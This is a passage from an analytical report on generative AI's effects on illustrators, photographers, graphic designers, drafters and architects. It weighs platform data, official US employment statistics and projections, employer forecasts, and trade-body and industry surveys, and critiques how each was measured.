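AI increased the output of artists who chose to use it. About 11 per cent of Lin's full sample had posted at least one AI-made work. The AI users who were already on DeviantArt when DreamUp arrived went on to post 55 to 60 per cent more than the comparison predicted. AI users who joined later often posted hundreds of works a month, though each work tended to get fewer downloads.

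On Pixiv, only about 0.5 per cent of established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI images. Newcomers who posted mainly AI images averaged 15 posts a month, compared with fewer than two for established illustrators. Most of the extra output therefore came from new competitors, although some established artists may have used AI to make unlabelled sketches. These figures don't measure what the adopters earned.

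### Commissioned photography

Stock libraries cannot supply pictures of a particular couple's wedding or a client's own portrait, so their sales data do not measure demand for such work. The stock site did not accept AI images for news use, so Goldberg and Lam could not observe what would happen if editors could buy them.

Advertising is harder to separate from stock. An agency that needs a picture of people in an office can commission a shoot, license a photograph or use an AI image. If agencies that once paid for shoots now license AI images for a few dollars, those licenses would count as growth in total sales in Goldberg and Lam's data, even though photographers had lost well-paid work. The data do not show what buyers would otherwise have done, so photographers' reports of lost commissions are more direct evidence.

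Lost income from stock images could also affect commissioned work. A photographer who earns less from licences may start photographing weddings, which would increase competition among wedding photographers even if AI replaced none of them.

### Payments to stock contributors

Some contributors' earnings per download had already fallen before image generators arrived. According to the trade site PhotographyTalk, Shutterstock's 2020 change to its royalties cut pay per download by 50 to 75 per cent. In May 2026 the company agreed to a $35 million settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over its subscription practices, which covered subscribers but not photographers.

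Stock companies now also pay contributors for the use of their work in AI training. On 17 September 2026 Adobe paid its fourth annual bonus to contributors whose work it had considered for training Firefly, its family of generative AI models. It based the bonus on the work considered for training in the year to June 2026 and the number of licences that work generated. Adobe used the same formula the year before, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025), but has given no details of future bonuses. AI-made images also count towards the bonus.

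The bonuses appear to be small. The highest 2025 payment that RedShark News found in user forums was around $400 for 10,000 photographs, or about four cents each. Suppose a photographer with that many pictures earned $2,000 a year from licences on a site like the one Goldberg and Lam studied. A 28 per cent fall in sales would cost the photographer $560, more than the bonus. The bonus would probably shrink as well, because it depends partly on licences.

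Shutterstock began exploring uses of its library beyond traditional creative work in 2021, and it now licenses content for AI training and pays contributors through its Contributor Fund. According to TurboSquid's help page for contributors of 3D models, *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*, the fund pools earnings from these deals and distributes them every three to six months. Contributors can opt out. In March, Shutterstock (2026) announced a major expansion of its training datasets and described data licensing as a rapidly growing business. The expansion would raise a photographer's income only if the fund grew faster than the number of pictures sharing it.

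PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports an estimate that Shutterstock's fund paid out $4.24 million in May 2023. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke made the estimate after asking 58 other photographers what they had received.

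## Employment, pay and job forecasts in official statistics

Stock sales and freelance job posts record what clients bought in particular markets. Official statistics cover a whole country and include salaried designers, who may never use a freelance platform. But these statistics count jobs and don't measure how much work or income each person has.

### Jobs and pay since 2022

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves the self-employed out of its payroll survey of employers but includes them in the job count it uses as a base for its projections. The table compares this fuller count for 2022 with a more recent one and gives employees' median pay from the payroll survey.

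| Occupation | Jobs in 2022 | Later count | Change | Median pay, May 2025 | Pay rise over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 270,900 | 265,900 (2024) | −1.8% | $62,960 | 2.7% |
| Photographers | 148,900 | 145,000 (2025) | −2.6% | $44,660 | 5.0% |
| Architects | 123,700 | 123,600 (2024) | −0.1% | $99,280 | 2.7% |
| Drafters | 197,300 | 180,200 (2025) | −8.7% | $68,090 | 4.1% |
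| All occupations | 164.5 million | 170.3 million (2025) | +3.5% | $50,980 | 3.0% |

All four occupations did worse than the job market as a whole, though only drafters lost a large share of their jobs. The counts come from different editions of the projections, so a change of one or two per cent may reflect revisions to the data.

In the year to May 2025, median pay in every row of the table rose slightly faster than US consumer prices, which rose by about 2.4 per cent. This is weak evidence that individual designers are doing well, because the median also rises when the lowest-paid people lose their jobs, even if nobody gets a raise.

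The payroll figures for graphic designers show a much sharper change. Employers had 212,720 graphic designers in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 214,260 in May 2024, according to *Graphic Designers salary*, a web page that reprints official data. Adobe's *economic state of creative professions* gives the official count for May 2025 as 197,830. Employment therefore fell by 16,430 jobs, or 7.7 per cent, between May 2024 and May 2025. The standard error of the 2023 count was 0.7 per cent, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall.

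The survey pools about three years of employers' answers, which should smooth out sudden changes, so either employers cut design jobs quickly or a change in methods or classification added to the fall. Changed job titles may also explain part of it, because the Bureau counts web and digital interface designers separately. A designer who left a staff job to freelance would disappear from the payroll count while still working. The figures are the strongest sign in the official data of falling employment among graphic designers, but they have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the loss AI caused.

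The payroll survey is much less useful for photographers, because 67 per cent of them were self-employed in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The survey missed about a fifth of graphic designers in 2024, judging by the gap between the two counts.

The count of photographers that includes the self-employed rose to 151,200 in 2024, then fell by 4 per cent in 2025. Applying the published self-employment shares gives roughly 51,000 photographers with an employer in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. The number of self-employed photographers fell by a smaller percentage.

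### Artists more and less exposed to language models

A falling job count could have many causes, so *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations with one another. It ranks them by exposure to large language models, which generate text. It then uses difference-in-differences on data from 2017 to 2024 to compare how the more and less exposed occupations changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

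Makridis used the payroll survey and the American Community Survey, a large household survey that also covers the self-employed. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall behind through 2023. Most estimates were close to zero, and a few were slightly positive. In some versions of the analysis, but not all, jobs grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023.

Exposure was more clearly associated with working hours than with earnings. One explanation Makridis offers is that work became more intensive, as artists tried more versions and spent more time coordinating with others. If artists are working longer for the same annual income, their hourly earnings have fallen, which data on annual earnings alone would not show.

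Makridis studied how artists use AI with data from the Gallup Workplace Panel, which surveyed the same workers repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. Artists used it mostly to generate ideas and support their creative work. Frequent users reported higher job satisfaction but also more burnout than others. Much of this pattern disappeared when Makridis followed individuals over time, which suggests that frequent users already had different jobs or attitudes. Using AI to generate ideas is consistent with augmentation, but the survey covers only people who still have work.

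For designers and photographers, the study's main weakness is its measure of exposure. A language model can draft an article but cannot replace a stock photograph, so the index may rank photographers as little exposed even though image generators compete with them directly. If language models cut writers' earnings by 4 per cent and image generators cut photographers' earnings by the same amount, the gap between the two groups would not change and the study would find no effect. If photographers lost more than writers, exposure to AI would appear to raise earnings. The near-zero result therefore does not rule out losses from image generators.

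A better test would rank occupations by how well image generators can do their tasks. It would start in mid-2022, when those tools became available, and include data from after 2024. Most official measures of exposure would not help much. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combined five existing measures to sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Most of the five leave out image and video generation, and three are based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. The categories also do not separate automation from augmentation.

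### How the Bureau allows for AI in its projections

The Bureau's job projections are separate from its exposure categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts with the labour force and the economy as a whole, then projects output and employment in each industry, and finally divides each industry's jobs among occupations. In simplified form, the last step for one occupation in one industry is

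projected jobs = industry's projected jobs × occupation's projected share

A projection of modest growth can already include some displacement, because economists at the Bureau can allow for a labour-saving tool by reducing an occupation's share of an industry's jobs. Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs, 20 per cent of them for graphic designers, and the Bureau expects the industry to grow by 10 per cent. With an unchanged share, the number of designers would rise from 20,000 to 22,000. If the Bureau expects AI to cut the share to 19 per cent, the projection becomes 20,900, a rise of 4.5 per cent. The number of designers would fall overall only if the share dropped below about 18.2 per cent.

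The Bureau reasons that generative AI will limit demand for graphic designers by speeding up first drafts, prototypes and repetitive tasks. It assumes that architects will instead use the time saved to take on wider roles. The Bureau does not publish an estimate of how demand responds to lower prices in either profession, so the contrast between them rests on judgement.

According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers image and video generation as well as language models, but generally adjusts a projection for AI only where it finds convincing evidence. Arts and design is one of the areas where it has made the most changes.

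The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in the final year, so it can project AI changing which occupations people work in, but not AI causing mass unemployment. It also assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would be higher but projected employment would be the same. The Bureau has no data on how the gains might differ between industries, so it does not estimate those differences.

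The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before. Screen-based design may well be such a case, given how quickly AI systems have improved on the Remote Labor Index. Employment may change more slowly, because employers take time to reorganise work, as the slow spread of CAD showed. But historical trends are a poor guide to demand for work that software could not do at all a few years ago.

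### What the Bureau projects

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imagine that! Creative careers with large projected job growth, 2024–34* (2026) gives projected job growth of 2.1 per cent for graphic designers and 3.9 per cent for architects. Newer projections, covering 2025 to 2035, came out in August 2026. The table compares growth rates from both sets with the Bureau's projections from a 2022 base.

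| Occupation | Projected growth, 2022–32 | More recent projection |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | +3.3% | +2.1% (2024–34) |
| Photographers | +4.1% | −1% (2025–35) |
| Architects | +4.8% | +3.9% (2024–34) |
| All drafters | −2.2% | +1% (2025–35) |
| Architectural and civil drafters | +0.6% | +5% (2025–35) |
| All occupations | +2.8% | +3.5% (2025–35) |

The outlook for graphic designers seems to have worsened again. CS Recruiters, a staffing company, reports that the Bureau now expects their employment to decline over the next decade because automated tools, including AI, make them more productive. That would bring the projection closer to recent payroll figures. The earlier projection of 2.1 per cent growth meant 5,700 extra jobs in ten years, but payroll employment fell by almost three times that number in the year to May 2025.

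The projected fall for photographers is small, about 1,000 jobs, but three years earlier the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected a gain of 6,100. The Bureau names smartphones as one reason for weaker demand and expects AI images to replace some stock photography. It also expects the number of self-employed photographers to grow as hobbyists enter the trade. If the total falls while self-employment grows, the number of photographers with an employer must fall. More hobbyists would not necessarily mean more paid work, since more photographers may be sharing the same customers.

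The Bureau expects companies to keep hiring commercial photographers for advertising, which may be too optimistic now that agencies can generate many generic scenes. Its expectation that people will keep wanting new portraits seems more likely to hold. Although the Bureau expects the total number of jobs to shrink, it projects 10,700 openings for photographers a year, all of them to replace people who leave. A young photographer could therefore still enter the field, but the projection doesn't cover what those openings would pay.

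The revision for drafters goes in the opposite direction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects CAD and BIM to reduce many kinds of drafting, and it projects a 6 per cent fall in employment for mechanical drafters. But it expects architectural and civil drafters to gain 5,400 jobs, because architects and engineers use drafters more in the early stages of design. This forecast is surprising because layout and rendering programs now do some early design work too.

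### Why other forecasts disagree

Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum were more pessimistic about graphic designers. For *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the Forum asked more than 1,000 employers in 55 economies how they expected the number of people in each job to change by 2030. Graphic designers ranked just outside the ten fastest-declining jobs, a worse position than in any earlier edition. The Forum suggested that generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work might be the reason.

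The survey measures what companies plan or expect, and managers can overestimate or underestimate the effects of a new tool. The respondents, which together employ more than 14 million people (about 14,000 each on average), are mostly large companies, so small studios and freelancers are barely represented. If a large company expects to need fewer staff designers because it will buy more work from agencies, the survey records a decline even though demand for design has not fallen.

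Part of the decline may also reflect designers changing job titles. In the same survey, user interface designers were among the fastest-growing jobs. The US projections are similar. According to Adobe, the Bureau projects 7 per cent growth for web and digital interface designers and a 12.4 per cent fall for desktop publishers. Some graphic designers can probably move into interface work, but it requires different skills, and AI tools such as Figma Make already automate parts of it.

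Twelve years before the Forum's survey, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) placed graphic designers in its low-risk group. It estimated an 8.2 per cent probability that computers could take over the occupation, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimates for photographers and architects were about 2 per cent each. Architectural and civil drafters, at around 50 per cent, were in the medium-risk group.

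To produce these estimates, Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine features of those jobs and used it to score the automation risk of 702 occupations. The features represented abilities they thought computers would struggle to match, including originality, knowledge of the fine arts, negotiation and manual dexterity. Jobs that needed a lot of originality or artistic knowledge therefore tended to score low.

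Image generators have since weakened that reasoning. Whether or not the software is original, people who vote without knowing who made each design now rate some AI designs about as highly as human ones. The estimate for graphic designers has not exactly failed, because Frey and Osborne were predicting whether computers could do the whole job, and the best AI systems still fail most complete design commissions. But little in their model indicated that software would take over image-making before it could reliably prepare a consistent set of drawings.

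The three forecasts also measure different things. The 8.2 per cent figure is the estimated probability that the occupation can be automated, not the share of designers expected to lose their jobs. It doesn't account for a tool that halves the time each project takes but still needs a designer. The Bureau does consider such tools, but it assumes gradual change and full employment. The employers in the Forum's survey had seen generative AI in use and were forecasting only their own staffing over the next five years. A designer could therefore have a job that computers cannot fully do, in an occupation that is growing slightly nationwide, at a company that plans to employ fewer designers.

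The direction that employers forecast seems to fit events best so far, since US payrolls have fallen, but one year of data from one country is too little to confirm this. The earlier falls in freelance demand also suggest that some of the effect may be outside payrolls, where neither the Forum nor the payroll survey would detect it.

### Architects and the construction cycle

Architects' employment needs a separate explanation because it depends on whether clients can afford to build. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and took them from near zero to above 5 per cent by July 2023. Developers borrow heavily, so higher rates make many projects unprofitable before design begins. A simple comparison of architects' employment before and after 2022 could not separate the effects of higher rates from those of image generators.

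The American Institute of Architects tracks demand with its Architecture Billings Index, a monthly survey of firms. It adds the percentage of firms whose billings rose to half the percentage whose billings stayed the same. If billings rose at 20 per cent of firms, stayed the same at 50 per cent and fell at 30 per cent, the index would be

20 + (50 ÷ 2) = 45

The index was below 50 in most months from October 2022 into 2025, which means that more firms had falling billings than rising ones in those months. It doesn't measure how much billings fell, so a long run of readings just under 50 could mean either a mild slump or a deep one.

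Interest rates are a much more plausible cause than AI for the start of the slump in architects' billings, which began before ChatGPT came out, when image generators were only a few months old. Falling billings alone cannot rule out an effect from AI, however, because clients might use software to do some of an architect's work or to bargain for lower fees.

Employment data show little sign of a large loss from either cause. The fuller count of architects barely changed between 2022 and 2024. Wagedex's *Architect Salary*, which reprints official figures, puts the number on payrolls at 106,770 in May 2025. In 2024, about 111,000 of the 123,600 architects had an employer, and the other 10 per cent were self-employed. The difference suggests a fall of about 4 per cent in architects on payrolls, but the two figures come from different series, and the way the Bureau compiles them may explain part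 of the gap.

Employment of architectural and civil drafters fell by 2.8 per cent between 2022 and 2025, the smallest fall among drafters, while employment of mechanical drafters fell by 15 per cent. This suggests that the building slump was not the main reason for drafters' job losses, because it should have hit architectural and civil drafters hardest. Public spending on roads and bridges may have protected civil drafters, whom the official figures do not separate from architectural drafters. Even so, a building slump cannot explain why mechanical drafters fared so much worse.

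Comparing architects' workload with staffing could help separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. If interest rates lead clients to build less, firms' billings and staff should fall together. If AI lets each architect do more, firms could handle the same work with fewer people, and billings per architect should rise unless competition pushes fees down. A recovery in construction will be the most informative period. If firms hire at their usual rate as billings grow, the earlier job losses were probably cyclical, but if hiring does not pick up, AI becomes a more likely explanation.

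AI also affects the construction cycle. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for data centres to support jobs in computing and electricity supply, and these buildings also have to be designed. A firm specialising in data centres could therefore hire more architects because of AI while a firm designing apartments cuts staff because of interest rates, and the national count of architects would change little.

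## What photographers, illustrators and graphic designers report

Trade associations, researchers and software companies have surveyed photographers and designers because job counts do not record why a photographer lost a commission. The results look contradictory. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, most of the photographers who answered a British trade body's survey in January 2026 had lost commissions to generative AI. But in *Photographers + AI* (2026), a survey run a month earlier by the photography platform VSCO, 83 per cent of respondents used AI and only 5 per cent felt threatened by it.

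### The Association of Photographers' surveys

The British trade body, the Association of Photographers (AOP), surveyed its roughly 3,000 members three times between September 2024 and January 2026. About 600 replied to the last survey. In the table, the 2024 figure comes from Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, and the others come from Videomaker.

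| | September 2024 | Early 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost commissioned work to generative AI | 30% | 58% | 58% |
| Average reported loss | – | £14,400 | £34,900 |
| Commissioned images licensed per person | – | 10,500 | 4,800 |
| Images on the photographer's website | – | 14,000 | 9,000 |

The share of photographers who had lost work nearly doubled in five months and then stayed the same, while the average loss rose by 142 per cent. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) misreports that rise as income being "down by 142%", which is impossible because a fall of 100 per cent would already leave photographers with nothing.

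The AOP also reports that members licensed 65 per cent fewer commissioned images, but the averages in the table fell by only 54 per cent. The 65 per cent figure is the fall in the total, which PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports went from 1.8 million images to 628,000. Dividing each total by its average suggests that about 170 people answered this question in 2025 and about 130 in 2026, so part of the fall in the total came from having fewer answers. With so few people, a handful of photographers who license tens of thousands of pictures could also change the average substantially.

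Estimates of the total loss vary even more. In *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, the AOP's chief executive, Isabelle Doran, put it at £43.2 million in early 2025, which is £14,400 multiplied by 3,000 members. PhotoWorkout's figure for 2026, calculated the same way, is £104.7 million. But the membership includes students, agents and businesses, so multiplying by 3,000 counts too many photographers.

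PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives a total almost ten times larger, £1,012 million. This figure seems to cover the whole country, because the AOP puts the number of professional photographers in the UK at about 50,000:

0.58 × 50,000 × £34,900 ≈ £1,012 million

This calculation uses £34,900 as the average loss among photographers who lost work, whereas the £104.7 million total is based on it being the average among all members. If the first reading is correct, the members' total would be at most about £61 million. The national figure also depends on wedding and school photographers having lost as much to AI as the AOP's members did, which is unlikely.

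### How income rose in the same year

The photographers who answered in 2026 also reported that their income had risen by 10 per cent in a year, according to PetaPixel. Reported losses can grow while income rises, because they are the gap between what photographers earned and what they think they would have earned. Of those who replied, 42 per cent reported no lost work.

The losses also include money that photographers would have passed on to others. Doran told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025) that members' turnover averaged about £105,000 before costs, and that a typical shoot costs between £29,000 and £100,000. One member had lost £100,000 of work, of which only about £20,000 was for the photography. The rest would have paid for equipment, post-production, a producer and a stylist. A photographer's own income therefore drops by much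 less than the value of the lost job, and much of the loss falls on people the AOP did not survey.

Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile. If turnover rose by 10 per cent, from £105,000 to £115,500, adding back the average losses gives £119,400 for the first year and £150,400 for the second. Members' turnover would therefore have grown by 26 per cent in one year without AI, or by about 20 per cent if the averages apply only to the 58 per cent who lost work.

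A boom of that size seems unlikely. Some members may have overestimated their losses, or a few very large losses may have raised the average loss. The two surveys may also have reached different people. Photographers who left the profession would probably have left the AOP too, which would raise the average income of those who remained. PhotoWorkout suggests that photographers made up for lost commissions by taking on more commercial work, but it offers no evidence for this.

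### Which work disappeared

Most AOP members work on commission in advertising, design and editorial, and fewer work in journalism, Doran explained in a talk reported in The Freelance's *This is for the future of humanity*. The losses are therefore probably concentrated in commercial photography. Some clients now ask members to pitch against a proposal made with AI. This is some of the most direct evidence of displacement in the surveys, because these photographers know they are competing with AI.

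The stock-site data could not show whether AI images were replacing commissioned shoots, but the AOP's members report that they were replacing some. The surveys contain much less information about wedding and portrait photography.

Two days after publishing its 2026 results, the AOP joined four other organisations to launch a report called *Brave New World?*, which calls for AI companies to get consent and pay for the work they train on. The report compiles surveys that the five organisations carried out between 2023 and 2025, as The Stage's *On the brink* explains, and its photography figures come from the AOP's previous survey. It therefore does not separately confirm the 58 per cent, although press coverage often presents the report and the survey together. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that the combined evidence comes from more than 10,000 people, but they include musicians,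 writers and performers. The report also warns that AI could "hollow out" Britain's £2.4 billion photography industry within five years, but this is a campaign's forecast, which the surveys it draws on could not establish.

### Illustrators

Fewer illustrators than photographers report losing work. According to WritersServices, a quarter of the illustrators in a survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors had lost work to generative AI by early 2024. Doran gives a later figure of 32 per cent, with an average loss of £9,262. The Society's chief executive told the Communications and Digital Committee that the share was "over a third", but she gave the same average loss, so she was probably rounding up Doran's figure.

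Illustrators' incomes also seem to be under pressure more widely. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 1,500 illustrators around the world in which income growth was declining. This does not mean that incomes fell, and publishers' budgets or the number of illustrators looking for work could also explain the slower growth.

AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*, which draws on conversations with agents and artists at the end of 2025, found that some illustrators had thrived, partly because clients would pay more for work with visible brushstrokes. Agents are well placed to notice such a premium, but they mostly represent illustrators who already have a reputation, and are unlikely to represent those whose clients only wanted something serviceable.

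### A survey of 378 visual artists

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 people who earn money from visual art, including illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists. Three-quarters made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States. To keep out impostors, the researchers asked for proof of profession, such as a portfolio, from the 343 people they recruited online. They found the other 35 at a professional convention or through artists they trusted.

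The survey found that 85 per cent of respondents never used generative AI in their work, and 88 per cent never used it to make images. Still, 45 per cent came across AI-made images in their work every day. Clients had given one 3D artist generated images as a starting point for a job. The table shows how many respondents reported harm to their careers.

| Reported effect of generative AI | Share of respondents |
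|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
| Less job security or less stable clients | 75% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Less individual bargaining power | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |

The gap between the first and last rows shows that roughly a third of respondents thought AI had reduced their opportunities but did not say it had reduced their income. They may have replaced the lost jobs with others, or judged opportunities by what they heard from colleagues. Income is the more reliable measure because people can check it against their accounts, but they still have to guess how much of a change is due to AI.

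A third of respondents said that clients or employers now expected work sooner, while 65 per cent had seen no change. Shorter deadlines could hurt artists who refuse to use AI more than those who use it. If other suppliers' use of image generators leads a client to allow three days for a job that used to take five, an artist working by hand must work longer days or turn the job down.

Pressure to use AI depended on the kind of client or employer. About a third of respondents said their clients or bosses encouraged it, a third reported discouragement, and the rest reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers who expected AI to save time. The artists whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers, and those clients worried about copyright, quality and their own reputations. One illustrator found that publishers enforced bans on AI while advertisers used it more and more,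 which fits the losses among the AOP's members.

Individual stories varied widely. One art director had been fired, and a graphic designer was surviving on a single freelance contract, "so hyper specific it is difficult to replace". But an illustrator who also makes traditional prints said the spread of AI images had brought in more customers.

Portfolio checks showed that the respondents were artists, but the sample may not be representative. The first author, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited them largely through social media contacts, and the invitation said that the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this could attract people with strong negative views. Of the respondents, 99 per cent disliked generative AI, 92 per cent of them strongly. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many artists reject AI, though it is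 good evidence of what happens to those who do.

### Why other surveys find that most photographers use AI

Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts as using AI. VSCO asked 401 photographers about AI of any kind. General tools such as ChatGPT were the most used, at 63 per cent, while fewer than 20 per cent used AI tools designed for photographers. When asked what they wanted from AI, 55 per cent chose help with production, such as editing and sorting pictures, and 36 per cent chose business tasks such as emails and pricing.

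Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* points out that the 83 per cent figure does not measure how many photographers use generative AI. Some of them do, since ChatGPT is generative, but drafting an invoice with it takes no work from another photographer. Doran similarly distinguishes editing features that help photographers from generators that compete with them. A photographer could use AI to sort 2,000 wedding pictures in the same month that an advertiser cancels a shoot and generates the images, in which case VSCO's survey would record augmentation and the AOP's would record displacement.

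Removing the hobbyists, who made up 44 per cent of VSCO's sample, would make its results look more favourable to AI. The photographers who earned money used AI more than the hobbyists did (88 per cent against 76) and felt more positive about it (49 per cent against 37), even though hobbyists have no commissions to lose.

The type of photography probably matters more. In VSCO's sample, 60 per cent did travel or lifestyle photography and 58 per cent landscapes or wildlife, while only 23 per cent did commercial work, the AOP's main field. VSCO also counted people with a small side income as working photographers, and losing an occasional portrait job matters much less to them than losing a £30,000 shoot does to a full-time professional.

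The figure of 5 per cent for those who felt threatened is also lower than it would have been if VSCO had asked respondents directly whether AI worried them. The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so respondents seem to have picked only one first reaction. The 32 per cent who chose "curious" may therefore include people who were also worried. VSCO's report gives no figure for lost commissions.

Companies that sell software to photographers benefit when AI looks normal and helpful. VSCO looked beyond its own users, but Aftershoot, another software company, did not. Digital Camera World's *64% of photographers say clients don’t even notice the use of AI* reports that Aftershoot surveyed more than 1,000 photographers who already used its product, and 81 per cent reported a better work-life balance. The survey would have missed anyone who had tried the product and stopped using it.

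Trade bodies have the opposite incentive, and Doran is open about it. The Freelance reports that she said in her talk that the AOP does its surveys "so we can push it back on government". The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, mentions reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles before the first question. Illustrators who have experienced none of these might well decide that the survey isn't meant for them.

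In December 2025, 43 per cent of British creative businesses used some form of AI and 24 per cent used it to create visual content, according to a survey in the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These businesses include software companies, so the figures are only a rough guide to design studios. The government concluded that it was still unclear whether AI would augment or displace creative workers.

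Adobe's June 2026 survey, *How Creatives are thinking about AI*, found that 40.9 per cent of graphic designers used AI every day, the highest share among four creative professions. But only half of the creative professionals in the survey felt excited about AI, and Adobe classed 41 per cent of all creatives as open to it but still deciding. Daily use therefore does not show that designers as a group welcome the tools. Some may use them because an employer insists, as several artists in a survey by Jiang and colleagues did.

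### How far to trust reports of lost work

Only about a fifth of AOP members replied in 2026, and those who had lost work had more reason to. Suppose they were twice as likely to reply as other members. If p is the true share who lost work, the share among the replies is

2p ÷ (2p + (1 − p)) = 0.58

which gives p ≈ 0.41. The headline would then overstate the problem considerably, but two in five members would still have lost work. In the extreme case where nobody outside the 600 had lost anything, the share would be about 12 per cent.

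The trend would be informative if the bias were the same in every survey, but the bias may have changed between the first two. The early 2025 survey coincided with a government consultation on copyright and AI, when the AOP was holding a meeting for members and drafting letters for them to send to politicians. This campaign may have drawn replies from angrier members, or made members quicker to blame AI for a quiet month. Some of the jump from 30 to 58 per cent could come from the campaign, although image generators were also improving quickly at the time.

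Photographers often don't know why a client stopped calling, because few clients explain. The client may have cut its budget, found somebody cheaper or hired a staff photographer. Several photographers can also report the same loss. If three of them pitch for a £30,000 shoot and the client generates the pictures with AI instead, all three can truthfully say they lost work to AI. If each reports the full fee, the survey records £90,000 of losses from a £30,000 job.

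Other errors make the losses look too small. A marketing manager who would once have asked photographers for quotes may now use an image generator instead, and no photographer hears about the job. People who have left the profession are also unlikely to answer a trade body's survey.

Despite these problems, surveys cover work that other sources miss. Freelance platforms and stock sites deal mostly in small jobs and cheap licences, whereas the shoots that AOP members describe cost tens of thousands of pounds. The members' accounts strongly suggest that AI has taken some expensive work, but they are much less useful for measuring how much.

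Clients would know more about demand for designers, since they decide whether to hire anyone. In Clutch's *90% of Businesses Use Graphic Designers as AI Reshapes Creative Work* (2026), 88 per cent of businesses used AI design tools, and 47 per cent had raised their graphic design budgets over the past year. Clutch runs a marketplace for finding design agencies, so it has an interest in showing healthy demand. The 90 per cent in the title would include businesses that still use designers but hire them less often than before, and a larger design budget may be paying for software. It would be more useful to ask businesses which jobs they now do with AI and what they last paid a person to do them.

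## What architects report and why their work differs

Architects have taken up AI quickly, but they report far fewer losses than photographers do. The best British evidence comes from three surveys by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), published in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The surveys cover what architects use AI for and what they fear from it, but are less useful for measuring its effect on jobs.

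### How many practices use AI

The widely quoted rise in AI use, from 41 to 59 to 74 per cent of practices, counts any practice that uses AI on even the occasional project. *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* (Croft and Benz, 2026), a law firm's summary, gives all three figures as use "at least occasionally". *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (CIC, 2026), a copy of RIBA's announcement on an industry body's website, describes the last two figures as practices using AI "for most projects". That is wrong for 2025, when RIBA (2025) found that only 14 per cent used it on most or all projects.

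| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | Over 500 | Just under 500 | – |
| Any use of AI | 41% | 59% | 74% |
| Use on most or all projects | 6% | 14% | – |
| Any use, small practices | – | 48% | 63% |
| Any use, medium practices | – | 64% | 84% |
| Any use, large practices | – | 83% | Over 90% |

RIBA collected replies to the first survey in October and November 2023, shortly before publishing *‘No turning back’* (2024), and to the second between January and April 2025. Neither RIBA's 2026 announcement nor Croft and Benz's account gives a sample size for the third. The pool of possible respondents also changed, since CIAT's *RIBA AI Survey 2026* (2026) invited architectural technologists, who specialise in the technical side of building design, to take part.

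People chose whether to answer, so those interested in AI may be overrepresented. RIBA also surveyed individual members, so a large practice can appear several times. But a different mix of firms cannot explain the whole increase, because AI use rose among small, medium and large practices.

Much of this use has little to do with designing buildings. In 2025, 89 per cent of those using AI used it for writing reports, 70 per cent for early pictures of a design and 58 per cent for specifications, the documents that set out a building's materials and standards. A practice that uses a chatbot to tidy its reports counts as an AI user even if its architects design as before.

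In 2026 the figures were 56 per cent for early pictures and 24 per cent for specifications or technical design. The drop from 2025 probably doesn't mean that architects have given up on these uses, because the 2025 figures included people who used AI only "rarely". Without them, the 2025 shares would have been about 53 and 42 per cent. The remaining drop for specifications may also reflect a change in the question.

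Croft and Benz report that 73 per cent of architects who used AI saw better productivity in 2026, but only 17 per cent thought their designs were better. A year earlier, 34 per cent of users had agreed that AI made their design work more efficient, and the same share had disagreed. The 2026 question covered the productivity of the whole practice, so quicker reports and emails would count towards it.

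### From the brief to the building site

A project starts with the brief, which sets out what the client needs. In RIBA's 2025 report, the architect Nenpin Dimka describes how language models can help draft a brief, search building rules and simulate the views of different users. Simulating a hospital patient's views might raise a useful question, but someone still has to ask real patients and find out whether the client can afford to act on their answers. Practices also have to decide what staff may do with these tools. Chris Fulton, digital director of the British practice ADP, describes its AI policy as a framework for making decisions, because fixed rules would soon be out of date.

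The tools do more at the concept stage, where layout programs can generate options and score each one against goals such as daylight or low energy use. A deep building might fit more flats on the site but leave some of them dark. The program can show that trade-off, but a person has to decide how many dark flats are acceptable.

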